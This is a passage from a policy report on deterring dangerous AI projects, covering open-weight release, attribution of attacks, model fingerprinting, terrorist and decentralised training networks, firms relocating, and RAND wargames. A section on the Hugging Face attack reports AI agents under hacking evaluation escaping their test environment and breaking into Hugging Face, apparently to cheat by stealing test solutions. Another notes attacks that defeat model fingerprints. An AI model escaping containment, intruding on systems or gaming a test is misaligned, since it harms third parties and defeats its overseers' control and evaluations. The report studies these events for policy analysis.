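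The challenger would also have less to gain. If sharing the technology reduced the value of winning from 1,000 to 200, deterring the challenger would require about an 84% chance of a strike, down from about 97%. Open release would then weaken the threat of sabotage but also make it less necessary.

This second argument works only if developers publish models with the abilities that could make one state dominant, such as automating AI research or designing new weapons. Those are the abilities developers have the most reason to keep secret. Other states would also need enough chips, because a country with ten servers could run the same model as a country with a million and still be far less powerful.

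For diffusion to be reassuring, a few months' lead must also not be decisive. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on detecting submarines tenfold. A state four months behind would then lack what used to be 40 months of progress, perhaps enough to expose its nuclear submarines before it could respond. Diffusion is therefore less reassuring in the rapid takeoff that MAIM was designed to prevent than it is if AI improves gradually.

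It also does not ease the fear that someone will lose control of an AI system. If a model could escape or improve itself dangerously, publishing it would multiply the number of people who might let that happen, so a state that feared this would have more reason to act before release.

The two arguments also have opposite implications for how long the lag should be. A longer lag gives defenders more time to use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get open models of the same quality, which is why AISI tracks it. But it also gives the leading state a longer monopoly.

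Publishing generally capable models with weak offensive skills, as Tencent and Moonshot have begun to do, would satisfy both sides if developers could separate general capability from offensive skill. GLM-5.3 shows why this may be difficult. Z.ai wanted a better coding agent and got one that was also very good at finding exploits, though some of that skill came from training Z.ai added on purpose. A programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand what an attacker could do with it, so removing a model's offensive skill might also weaken the coding ability that makes people want to download it.

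## Identifying who is behind a project or release

A state can't punish those behind an AI project or release without knowing who they are. MAIM's threats partly avoid this problem, because a rival that knows where a suspicious project's data centre is can sabotage it without knowing who is funding it. Identification matters when a state wants to deter something it can't stop in advance, such as an anonymous release of dangerous weights or a cyberattack on its own AI facilities. If the state may punish the wrong party, attackers have less to fear and everyone else gains less by holding back.

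Suppose investigators have a forensic test that matches the guilty party 95% of the time and any innocent party 5% of the time. They consider N suspects equally likely to be guilty, test one of them and get a match. The chance that this suspect is guilty is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05(N − 1)).

| Suspects | Chance that a match is guilty | Innocent matches expected if they test everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.05 |
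| 5 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 28% | 2.45 |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but each extra suspect adds another innocent party who might match. If a state gains 1 by punishing the culprit and loses 3 by punishing someone else, it should act only when it is at least 75% sure. A match makes it that sure with seven suspects but not with eight, so a state following this rule would not punish the culprit if there were eight suspects.

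Better evidence can make up for a longer list of suspects. With fifty suspects, a second independent clue pointing to the same suspect raises the chance that they are guilty from 28% to 88%. But clues are often not independent, since an attacker who can plant one false clue can probably plant two.

### How one aggressive state shelters the others

The discussion so far has assumed that suspects behave the same way however the defender interprets the evidence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) lets them adapt to that interpretation. In its model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity at a time, and it attacks if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender sees imperfect evidence and retaliates against a suspect only if it is sure enough of that suspect's guilt.

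Leaving out false alarms, the chance that suspect i is guilty is

pᵢmᵢ / (p₁m₁ + … + pₙmₙ),

where p is how often a suspect attacks when it can, and m is how often its attacks leave the evidence in question. Suppose 80% of B's attacks leave a certain trace, as do 20% of A's. If both attack equally often, the trace implies that B is guilty with 80% probability. If A starts attacking four times as often as B, the figure falls to 50%. A defender that needs 75% certainty no longer punishes B, so B can attack more freely.

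When B attacks more, A in turn becomes less suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. The process still settles at a single equilibrium because suspicion depends on relative rates of attack. If all the attackers doubled their rates, none would become less suspect.

This conflicts with Zagare's advice to concentrate on the first challenger, which assumes the defender can identify that challenger. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues argue that a US policy focused on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to become more aggressive.

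The model assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it were certain who the culprit was, and that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. It also assumes that attackers don't care what happens to each other. A third AI state that hoped the two leaders would fight would have an even stronger reason to let one of them take the blame.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

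Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in evidence never weaken deterrence, while others can.

| Change | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more attacks and always identifying the new culprits correctly | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more attacks while identifying culprits as well as before | Never weakens it |
| Missing attacks that the defender used to detect but couldn't pin on the culprit | Never weakens it |
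| Detecting more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can weaken it |
| Refining evidence that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation | Can weaken it |

In one example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure.

1. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly sees the rest as Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with 76% probability, so Iran retaliates. It also retaliates after attacks that look Saudi, which always are.
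2. Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi with only 38% probability, so Iran stops retaliating after one.
3. Saudi Arabia now attacks at every opportunity. The chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli falls to 62%, and Iran stops retaliating after those too.
4. Both countries attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

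The other harmful change can occur with only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code in an attack proves North Korea's guilt, but the United States becomes less willing to retaliate when the code is missing, because its absence now suggests innocence. In the paper's example, North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%. A watermark in an AI model's output might have the same effect, because an attack without the watermark would look less like the work of the company that uses it.

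The model also raises a problem for MAIM's ladder of escalating responses. Adding a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure of the culprit may choose it over a harsher one. Adding a more damaging option always strengthens deterrence in the model, but the model leaves out some dangers of severe retaliation, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. A defender can also deter more by committing to a policy in advance. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, the best policy may call for less retaliation than the defender would choose without that commitment.

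An attacker that can imitate others does best by imitating an actor that is aggressive and easy to identify. American officials say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Open-weight models make a similar trick easy, since anyone can carry out an attack with a Chinese model to make China look responsible.

### Tracing a model's weights and outputs

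Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same data. Further training usually leaves much of the original pattern in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and colleagues, uses this to test whether one model derives from another. One version compares the two models' weights, then repeats the comparison after shuffling one model's internal units. If the weights are far more similar in their original order than when shuffled, the models are probably related. Across 210 pairs of open-weight models, the method identified every related pair, and it still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

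Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that matches the units by their activity. It still works after someone shuffles the units or even retrains individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact error rate.

When a model's weights are secret, investigators have to compare its outputs with those of other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena's *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this method on more than 600 models. Between 5% and 10% of the matches it reported were wrong, and it missed 10% to 20% of the derived models. The largest models tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2's 753 billion, so the error rates may not apply to models that large.

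*LLMmap* (2025), by Pasquini and colleagues, used as few as eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. This is much stronger than the 95% test above, because a 5% error rate spread over the 41 other versions averages only about 0.1% for each. But the model has to be on the list, and an attacker's model will not usually answer an investigator's questions.

The strongest output test uses the order in which a model saw its training data. Models memorize examples seen later in training slightly better, and traces of that order survive fine-tuning. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, a link as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times, so the risk of a false match stays low even with a long list of suspects. However, the test needs the original developer's training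 records, and that developer may be the party under suspicion.

Fingerprints that survive ordinary retraining may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), by Nasery and colleagues, describes attacks that defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

Distillation is harder to prove because the new model can start from its own random weights, so a weight test would find nothing. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-text detectors, reported in 2025 that its classifiers attributed 74% of texts by DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI. Its reported false-positive rate of 0.04% covers only how often the classifiers confuse texts by different known models. R1 could have picked up OpenAI's style without distillation, from the many ChatGPT texts on the web.

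A developer can get better evidence by watermarking its outputs. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on watermarked text can leave a detectable trace even when that text makes up only 5% of the training data. Account records are another source of evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It based the accusation on IP addresses and other account data that outsiders could not check.

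### How often investigators trace attacks

*Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, examines a decade of terrorist attacks. Investigators identified the perpetrators of 97% of the attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press argue that tracing a nuclear attack from the terrorists to a state would also be fairly easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and most terrorist groups have few sponsors.

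A catastrophic attack would prompt a huge investigation, and if it required frontier AI, only a handful of developers could have built the model. But the list of suspects would grow quickly once someone published an equally capable model, which has recently taken about four to seven months. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project could also be harder to identify than terrorists, who often claim responsibility, because it may want to stay hidden.

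Nobody knows the equivalent success rate for cyberattacks, because few cases end in a confession or trial that could confirm the official conclusion. The time it takes to name a culprit also varies widely. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures within four weeks, but the United States and Britain took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for the 2017 NotPetya attack. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says the United States did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of thefts from military networks in the early 2000s, because attribution was difficult.

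Early conclusions can be badly wrong. In 1998 the Pentagon blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. The United States sent a strike team there before learning that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, as Baliga and colleagues recount. Iran did not realise that Stuxnet was attacking its centrifuges, and for more than a year it blamed their failures on faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage from within.

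### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. No one identified the agents until a week after the intrusion ended.

| Date | What investigators knew |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it doesn't know which model was behind it |
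| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events from an attack but could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face's chief executive suspected a frontier developer because the attack was so sophisticated.

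The key clue came when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored stolen material. Hugging Face could show what the intruder had done, and OpenAI could connect the account and credentials to its own test.

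The server name was a strong clue, but not proof, that OpenAI was the attacker. The agents had taken over that server, so OpenAI could have looked like another victim. They had also launched part of the attack from an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, so an investigator who traced that traffic back one step would have found an innocent party.

If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might still have identified it. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and police could have demanded records from the company that hosted the storage account. But this would probably have taken longer and might have left only a suspicion that OpenAI could deny. Meanwhile, criminals and foreign governments would have remained plausible suspects.

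OpenAI may have had no legal duty to come forward. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena examine incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the attack arguably did not meet that test.

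Disclosure also depends on the developer knowing what its systems have done. In late June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious network activity to the same kind of test but decided they did not need to stop it. If a foreign government had demanded an explanation on 17 July, it would have received a sincere but false denial.

### The developer, the state and the intent

Identifying the model used in an attack does not necessarily identify who used it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had both built and run the models, but anyone can run an open-weight model. Proof that an attack used GLM-5.3 would identify Z.ai as the developer, but a criminal in Brazil or an American intelligence agency could have carried out the attack.

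Showing that a state was behind an attack takes other evidence, such as payments, orders or intercepted messages. Nothing published suggests that the US government directed the attack on Hugging Face. But a similar lack of evidence might not convince a rival government that found OpenAI's agents in its own networks, because it couldn't tell a well-hidden order from no order at all. The legal test for treating a company's conduct as the state's is stricter still.

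Intent can remain unclear even after the developer confesses. OpenAI says its models were trying to solve the test they had been given. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion and supports this account, concluding that it was an attempt to cheat by obtaining the solutions (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). This is better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, because Hugging Face, as the victim, had less reason to excuse the attack.

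OpenAI's staff had intended to test hacking skills, not to attack Hugging Face. English computer-crime law deals poorly with unintended attacks like this, because it is less clear how it applies to careless containment, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Deterrence has a similar difficulty, because a threat of retaliation could not have changed a decision that nobody at OpenAI made. But it might persuade a company to contain its agents better.

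### What public proof requires

A government may be sure enough of who attacked it to retaliate but unable to convince anyone else. Other states will want evidence they can check, a clear link from the attack to the accused, and reasons to rule out a false flag. Publishing such evidence can reveal the accuser's spies or surveillance methods. The FBI withheld some of its evidence against North Korea in the Sony case for this reason, and several independent security experts doubted its conclusion.

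The evidence in the Hugging Face case is unusually strong because OpenAI admitted something that harmed its reputation, and Hugging Face's records matched OpenAI's account. Outside reviewers, including the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research, also examined the evidence. But METR and Redwood reviewed it at OpenAI's request and looked only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their work is better evidence of what the agents did than of how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

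Published weights allow the most open kind of proof because anyone can repeat the test, but investigators still need to show how often unrelated models look equally similar. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The group concluded that Huawei had copied Alibaba's model, which Huawei denied. Without a reliable error rate, the correlation can't establish that the accusation is true.

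Several governments can make an accusation more persuasive by endorsing it together. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommended that the United States develop joint attribution with its allies, after players in seven crisis games struggled to attribute attacks quickly enough to respond. Joint attribution would be most persuasive if each ally had its own evidence instead of relying on the same American report.

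## Groups and networks without territory

A state that knows who attacked it may still find nothing to threaten. Governments have cities, power stations and data centres that they cannot move, but a terrorist group or a network of volunteers training an AI model together over the internet may have none of these.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many analysts concluded that deterrence could not work against terrorists. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote that they "lack a return address" for retaliation. Some terrorists are willing to die, and some want their enemy to hit back because civilian deaths attract recruits. A group may also be unable to keep a bargain. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, warn that leaders who urge restraint risk being killed by followers who feel betrayed.

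### Threatening the parts of a network

The main reply is that a terrorist organisation consists of people who value different things. Davis and Jenkins describe al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers and sympathetic communities. A bomber may accept death, but a wealthy secret donor has a comfortable life to lose. Even committed leaders dislike operations that look likely to fail. Davis and Jenkins still consider deterrence alone too narrow and naive, and would combine threats with persuasion, inducements and force.

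In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) are more optimistic about threats, which they argue work best early in a plot, when its success is still uncertain. Suppose a supplier values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 40 if the police caught him. Early on, the plot has a 5% chance of success, so helping is worth 5 to him, and a 12.5% risk of arrest is enough to deter him. Once everything is ready and the chance of success is 60%, helping is worth 60, so even certain arrest would not deter him.

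AI could weaken this kind of deterrence. If a model's advice raised the early chance of success from 5% to 20%, deterring the supplier would require a 50% risk of arrest. The model might also replace a chemist or programmer whom the police could have deterred.

Trager and Zagorcheva suggest deterring people who fear neither prison nor death by threatening their political goals. Most of the 42 foreign groups then on the US terrorist list were mainly fighting local conflicts in which the United States had little stake. The United States could offer to stay out of a group's conflict if the group refused to help al-Qaeda, and threaten to intervene if it did help. This fails against a group whose aims are entirely opposed to the state's, because the state has nothing to offer.

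A state facing several groups may lack the resources to punish them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it threaten to focus its punishment on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be less violent than the others. This works only if every group is willing to moderate. If one is determined to be the most dangerous, it will be punished and the rest will not, much as one aggressive attacker protects the others from punishment when attribution is poor.

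### Two armed groups in the southern Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva test their argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The MILF kept fighting after the Philippine army captured its main base, Camp Abubakar, in 2000. It had let al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian terrorist group, train fighters in its camps.

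After September 2001, the United States and the Philippines threatened to put the MILF on the US terrorist list, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The US ambassador warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid if the group kept its links with Jemaah Islamiah. The MILF also risked losing possible political concessions, because the Philippine government was negotiating over some of its demands.

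In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later provided the army with intelligence and operational support against kidnapping gangs, and cooperated against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller armed group.

The United States and the Philippines had tried force against Abu Sayyaf in an operation from January to July 2002 that involved about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops. The troops killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived, two of the three hostages died, and the group moved to another island. Its later bombings killed an American soldier.

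This is better evidence than many claimed successes of deterrence, because the MILF had earlier worked with al-Qaeda, which shows that it had wanted to do what the threats were meant to stop. The comparison with Abu Sayyaf is weaker, since that group seemed to want ransom money more than self-rule and might not have responded to the same offer. The MILF's peace talks had also begun before the threats, so the talks may explain some of its later cooperation.

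The MILF did not fully control its area either. In January 2015, Philippine police killed a Jemaah Islamiah bomb-maker in a district where both the MILF and a breakaway faction operated, and 44 officers died in the fighting. The MILF also had camps, territory and a government to bargain with, all of which an online network would lack.

### Repression and conciliation in Israel

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, compared 1,208 Palestinian attacks on Israeli targets with Israeli government actions reported by Reuters between 1987 and 2004. They classed actions such as arrests, curfews and missile strikes as repressive, and actions such as talks and troop withdrawals as conciliatory. They then examined whether each kind led to more or fewer attacks the following month, controlling for the number of attacks in the previous four months.

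Repression did not reduce attacks in any of the three periods studied. During the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2004, the estimates imply that ten additional repressive actions in a month led to about 23% more attacks the next month, while five additional conciliatory actions led to about 24% fewer.

Conciliation looks less effective in the calmer period from 1993 to 2000. The estimates imply that attacks rose with the number of conciliatory actions up to about 12 a month and then began to fall. Attacks dropped below the level expected with no conciliation only at about 25 actions a month, more than twice the monthly average.

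Other researchers disagree about both findings. *Examining the effect of repressive and conciliatory government actions on terrorism activity* (Bejan and Parkin, 2015) used the same Israeli data with a method that allowed for attacks and government actions influencing each other. It found that repression reduced attacks and conciliation had no effect. *Examining the state repression-terrorism nexus* (Hsu and McDowall, 2020) also allowed for influence in both directions but found that repression increased attacks.

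News reports may also misrepresent government policy, because governments publicise concessions and hide repression. In *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, Alimi and Maney (2022) used declassified security records for 1987 to 1992 and found no support for the claim that conciliation reduced attacks.

These studies measure whether attacks tend to rise or fall after a month with more repression. They can't separate deterrence from other effects, because an arrest may frighten one person, remove another from the fight and anger a third. They also can't show what would happen without repression, since Israel used some every month. They give good reason to doubt that harsh retaliation reliably deters attacks, but they don't test threats against financiers or suppliers.

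### Terrorist groups using released models

A terrorist group running a published model on its own server depends on fewer outsiders than one using a company's online service. Governments can still threaten the people who fund it, rent it computers or sell it models with the safeguards removed.

State sponsors are easier to deter. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that even a highly motivated sponsor will not support a very large attack, because it can expect a proportionately large response. Davis and Jenkins propose that the United States threaten any state that even tolerates terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and that it require less evidence of guilt than usual. Requiring less evidence would be dangerous after an AI attack, because the trail might lead through rented servers in a country whose government knew nothing about the attack.

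Davis and Jenkins also suggest convincing people in the Middle East that an epidemic started in the United States would reach their own communities. This might deter a group that wants to protect a population. It would not deter a group that welcomed mass death, and it would not work for most cyberattacks, which pose no comparable danger to the attackers' own side.

Governments have to rely mainly on denial against the most committed groups, making an attack too difficult or unlikely to succeed. For biological weapons, they can require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen customers and the sequences they order. A group can use a model to learn how to make a pathogen, but it still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but in 1993 it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over Tokyo.

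For cyberattacks, denial means repairing software quickly and keeping backups. This won't protect everyone, because hackers can move on to an organisation that repairs its software slowly. Al-Qaeda made a similar choice in 1998, when it bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania partly because American sites elsewhere were better protected.

### How a network trains a model

Training normally happens in one large data centre because the chips must share updates constantly, often several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. The links inside a data centre carry roughly 100 to 1,000 times more data than internet connections, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*. Pluralis, which develops decentralised training, argues that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents it.

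In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo that needs much less communication:

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. It trains that copy on its own data for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. It works out how its weights have changed and sends those changes to the other sites.
4. The sites combine the changes into one update, apply it to the shared model and start again.

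In tests with eight sites and small models, this worked about as well as constant communication while exchanging 500 times less data.

For a model with 72 billion parameters, an update is 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, which is far too slow if the sites need to communicate every second but tolerable if they communicate every few hours. Compressing the update to two bits per parameter cuts the time to about two and a half minutes.

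Memory is a harder limit. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a member with 16 H100 chips could hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. Members can train a larger model by each holding only part of it, but they must then exchange data during every training step.

The largest training runs over the internet have used far less computation than those for frontier models. The US company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 112 H100 GPUs across three continents. Covenant-72B, one of the largest documented internet runs, followed in early 2026 and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. The table's figures for these two models are calculated from the model and dataset sizes their developers reported, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

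| Model | Where it was trained | Operations | Share of Grok 4's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Developer's computing clusters | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Developer's computing clusters | 6.6 × 10^25 | 13% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Developer's computing clusters | 5 × 10^26 | 100% |

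### Whether dispersal defeats threats

At present, a group could not pull ahead of the leading companies with a thousandth of the computation that one of them used in 2025. Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3, a stronger model it released in November 2025, on a single cluster of 512 chips.

The gap in computation between internet training runs and frontier runs may not be closing. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, roughly 16 months later. That is a little under fivefold growth a year, about the same as the recent trend at the frontier. If internet runs grew twentyfold a year instead, and the frontier kept its current pace, they would close a thousandfold gap in about five years.

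But a network could become dangerous without catching up. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, and training runs over the internet keep growing fivefold each year, those runs could match Grok 4's abilities about two and a half years after Covenant-72B. The network's model would probably be far behind the best models by then, so the network would be unlikely to dominate anyone. A state that feared terrorism or loss of control would still have reason to worry about what the model could do. A network can also avoid most of the work by starting from a published model.

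Large companies can disperse their training too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by one company across several large sites from community projects run over the internet. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a ten-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. If the sites were equal in size, bombing one would remove only about 8% of the computing power. But a rival could still see the sites and threaten the company and its government.

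### Threatening a training network

MIRI's draft agreement allows up to 16 H100s to go unmonitored. At the speed assumed earlier, about 530 people with 16 each could together perform as many operations in three months as Epoch estimates were used to train GPT-5. Their chips would be worth about $265 million. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores delays and the limit on memory, but it shows how members who each obeyed the hardware limit could together break the training limit.

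Striking such a network would be very difficult. If its members were spread evenly over 30 countries, shutting down everyone in one country would slow the run by only about 3%. Stopping it by force would require many governments to act, and each could wait for the others to do it.

Individual members may be much easier to deter than a government seeking superintelligence. If someone earns $2,000 a month by lending the network chips worth $500,000, a monthly risk of just over 0.4% that the police will seize those chips makes the expected loss larger than the income. Governments can also threaten the developers with prosecution and cut off the company or cryptocurrency that pays the members. A member's own government is best placed to do this, and other states would have to press it to act.

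Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, suggests how much such threats can achieve. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder money. Dutch and American prosecutors later won convictions against two of its developers. Use of the program fell after the sanctions, but nobody could switch it off because it ran on computers around the world. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that the department lacked the authority to sanction the program's unchangeable code.

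A training network is more vulnerable than Tornado Cash because it needs expensive chips working together for months. If it accepts strangers, a state can also join under many names and submit harmful updates. Networks check what their members send, so this attack might fail, but it doesn't require the state to find every building that houses the chips. The state has to act before the network publishes the finished model.

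### Firms that could move abroad

A company under pressure from its government might move its project to a more permissive country. It can copy a model's weights abroad in hours and fly out key staff in a day. Moving a data centre takes far longer, so the company would probably rent computing power from someone else. Anyone trying to deter the company could then threaten its new provider or host government, which both have fixed locations.

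The old home state also keeps some leverage. Suppose a company would lose 50 by stopping a project and 20 by moving abroad, so it prefers to move. If its home government can also exclude it from a market worth 40, it would lose 60 by moving and does better to stop. This threat is strongest when the home market is large, and weakest when the company expects superintelligence to be worth far more than its present business.

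Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, left China in 2017 and for years claimed to have no headquarters. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges, including violations of anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder resigned and later served four months in prison. The United States could punish Binance without hosting it because the company had American customers and its founder did not want to live as a fugitive. But the threat of punishment had not prevented years of violations, and President Trump pardoned the founder in 2025.

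An AI company would also need to keep its supply of chips. An American company that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape US control could lose its exemption from November's export rule and have to ask the US government for permission to expand.

China has shown that it too will pursue a company that leaves. Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and technology transfer.

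A home state's threats are least useful against a company that has already moved its weights and staff abroad, has enough computing power there and is protected by a government that wants the project. The home state could try to prevent such a move by controlling exports of weights and guarding them against theft by insiders. If that failed, it would have to treat the project as foreign and either bargain with the new host or prepare to defend itself against what the project might produce.

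## Simulation exercises with several states and firms

A government whose leading AI company had moved abroad would have to deal with the company, its new host and its rivals at once. No government has faced such a crisis, so researchers ask people to act one out. In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of officials or executives and discuss how to respond to a scenario. In a wargame, they also make moves against each other, and rules or a referee decide the results.

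### What a game can show

Exercises are good at revealing options that planners have missed and tasks that nobody has taken on. If players responding to a simulated attack on a data centre spend half an hour working out who should call the company, a real government can fix that problem, even if such an attack is unlikely.

A game can't show how likely an attack is, because the organisers choose the scenario. It is also a poor guide to how often governments would make a particular choice. If all seven groups in a series decide to retaliate, the true rate of retaliation among similar groups could plausibly be as low as 65%, even if the seven were a random sample. Players risk neither their lives nor their careers, so they may be bolder than real leaders.

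Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues note in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-off events without rigorous data collection. An experimental wargame repeats the same game many times and changes one feature at random, so researchers can measure its effect. This requires fixed rules, which usually make the game less realistic. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues, however, that strict rules still leave room for creativity, as they do in chess.

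### RAND's crisis committees

RAND's Infinite Potential series consists of two-hour tabletop exercises about advanced AI. Players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. According to Girven, the team ran 52 games using nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That works out to about 13 players per game.

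RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a game run seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China ran an information campaign that exploited American anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled with attribution because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. They also found gaps between federal and state governments, which matters because formal models usually treat each country as a single player.

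RAND also concluded that coordination with allies was essential but underdeveloped. No one played an ally, so this is a judgement about existing institutions. A game in which Japan and Germany had their own players might have shown them refusing to help, or helping faster than the Americans expected. China followed a script too, so the players' threats could not change its behaviour. The finding about slow attribution is better supported, because players had to interpret confusing evidence. But the organisers made it confusing on purpose, and a two-hour game can't show how many days a real investigation would take.

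*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to MAIM's central case. Players in six games learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

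Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about the technology's safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. How seriously players considered steps that might destabilise relations with China depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. In Zagare's double deterrence game, by contrast, each player has fixed preferences. If real officials were this divided, China would have trouble predicting the American response even with perfect intelligence about American weapons.

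The company in Two Moonshots was also scripted. It could ask for help, but it couldn't move abroad, conceal its results or play the two governments off against each other. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report four more games with the same kind of American committee. After a scenario about AI and biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, proposed monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and improving early warning. These reports are useful for identifying what one government lacks, but they can't show how several governments would respond to each other.

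### Middle powers in a crisis

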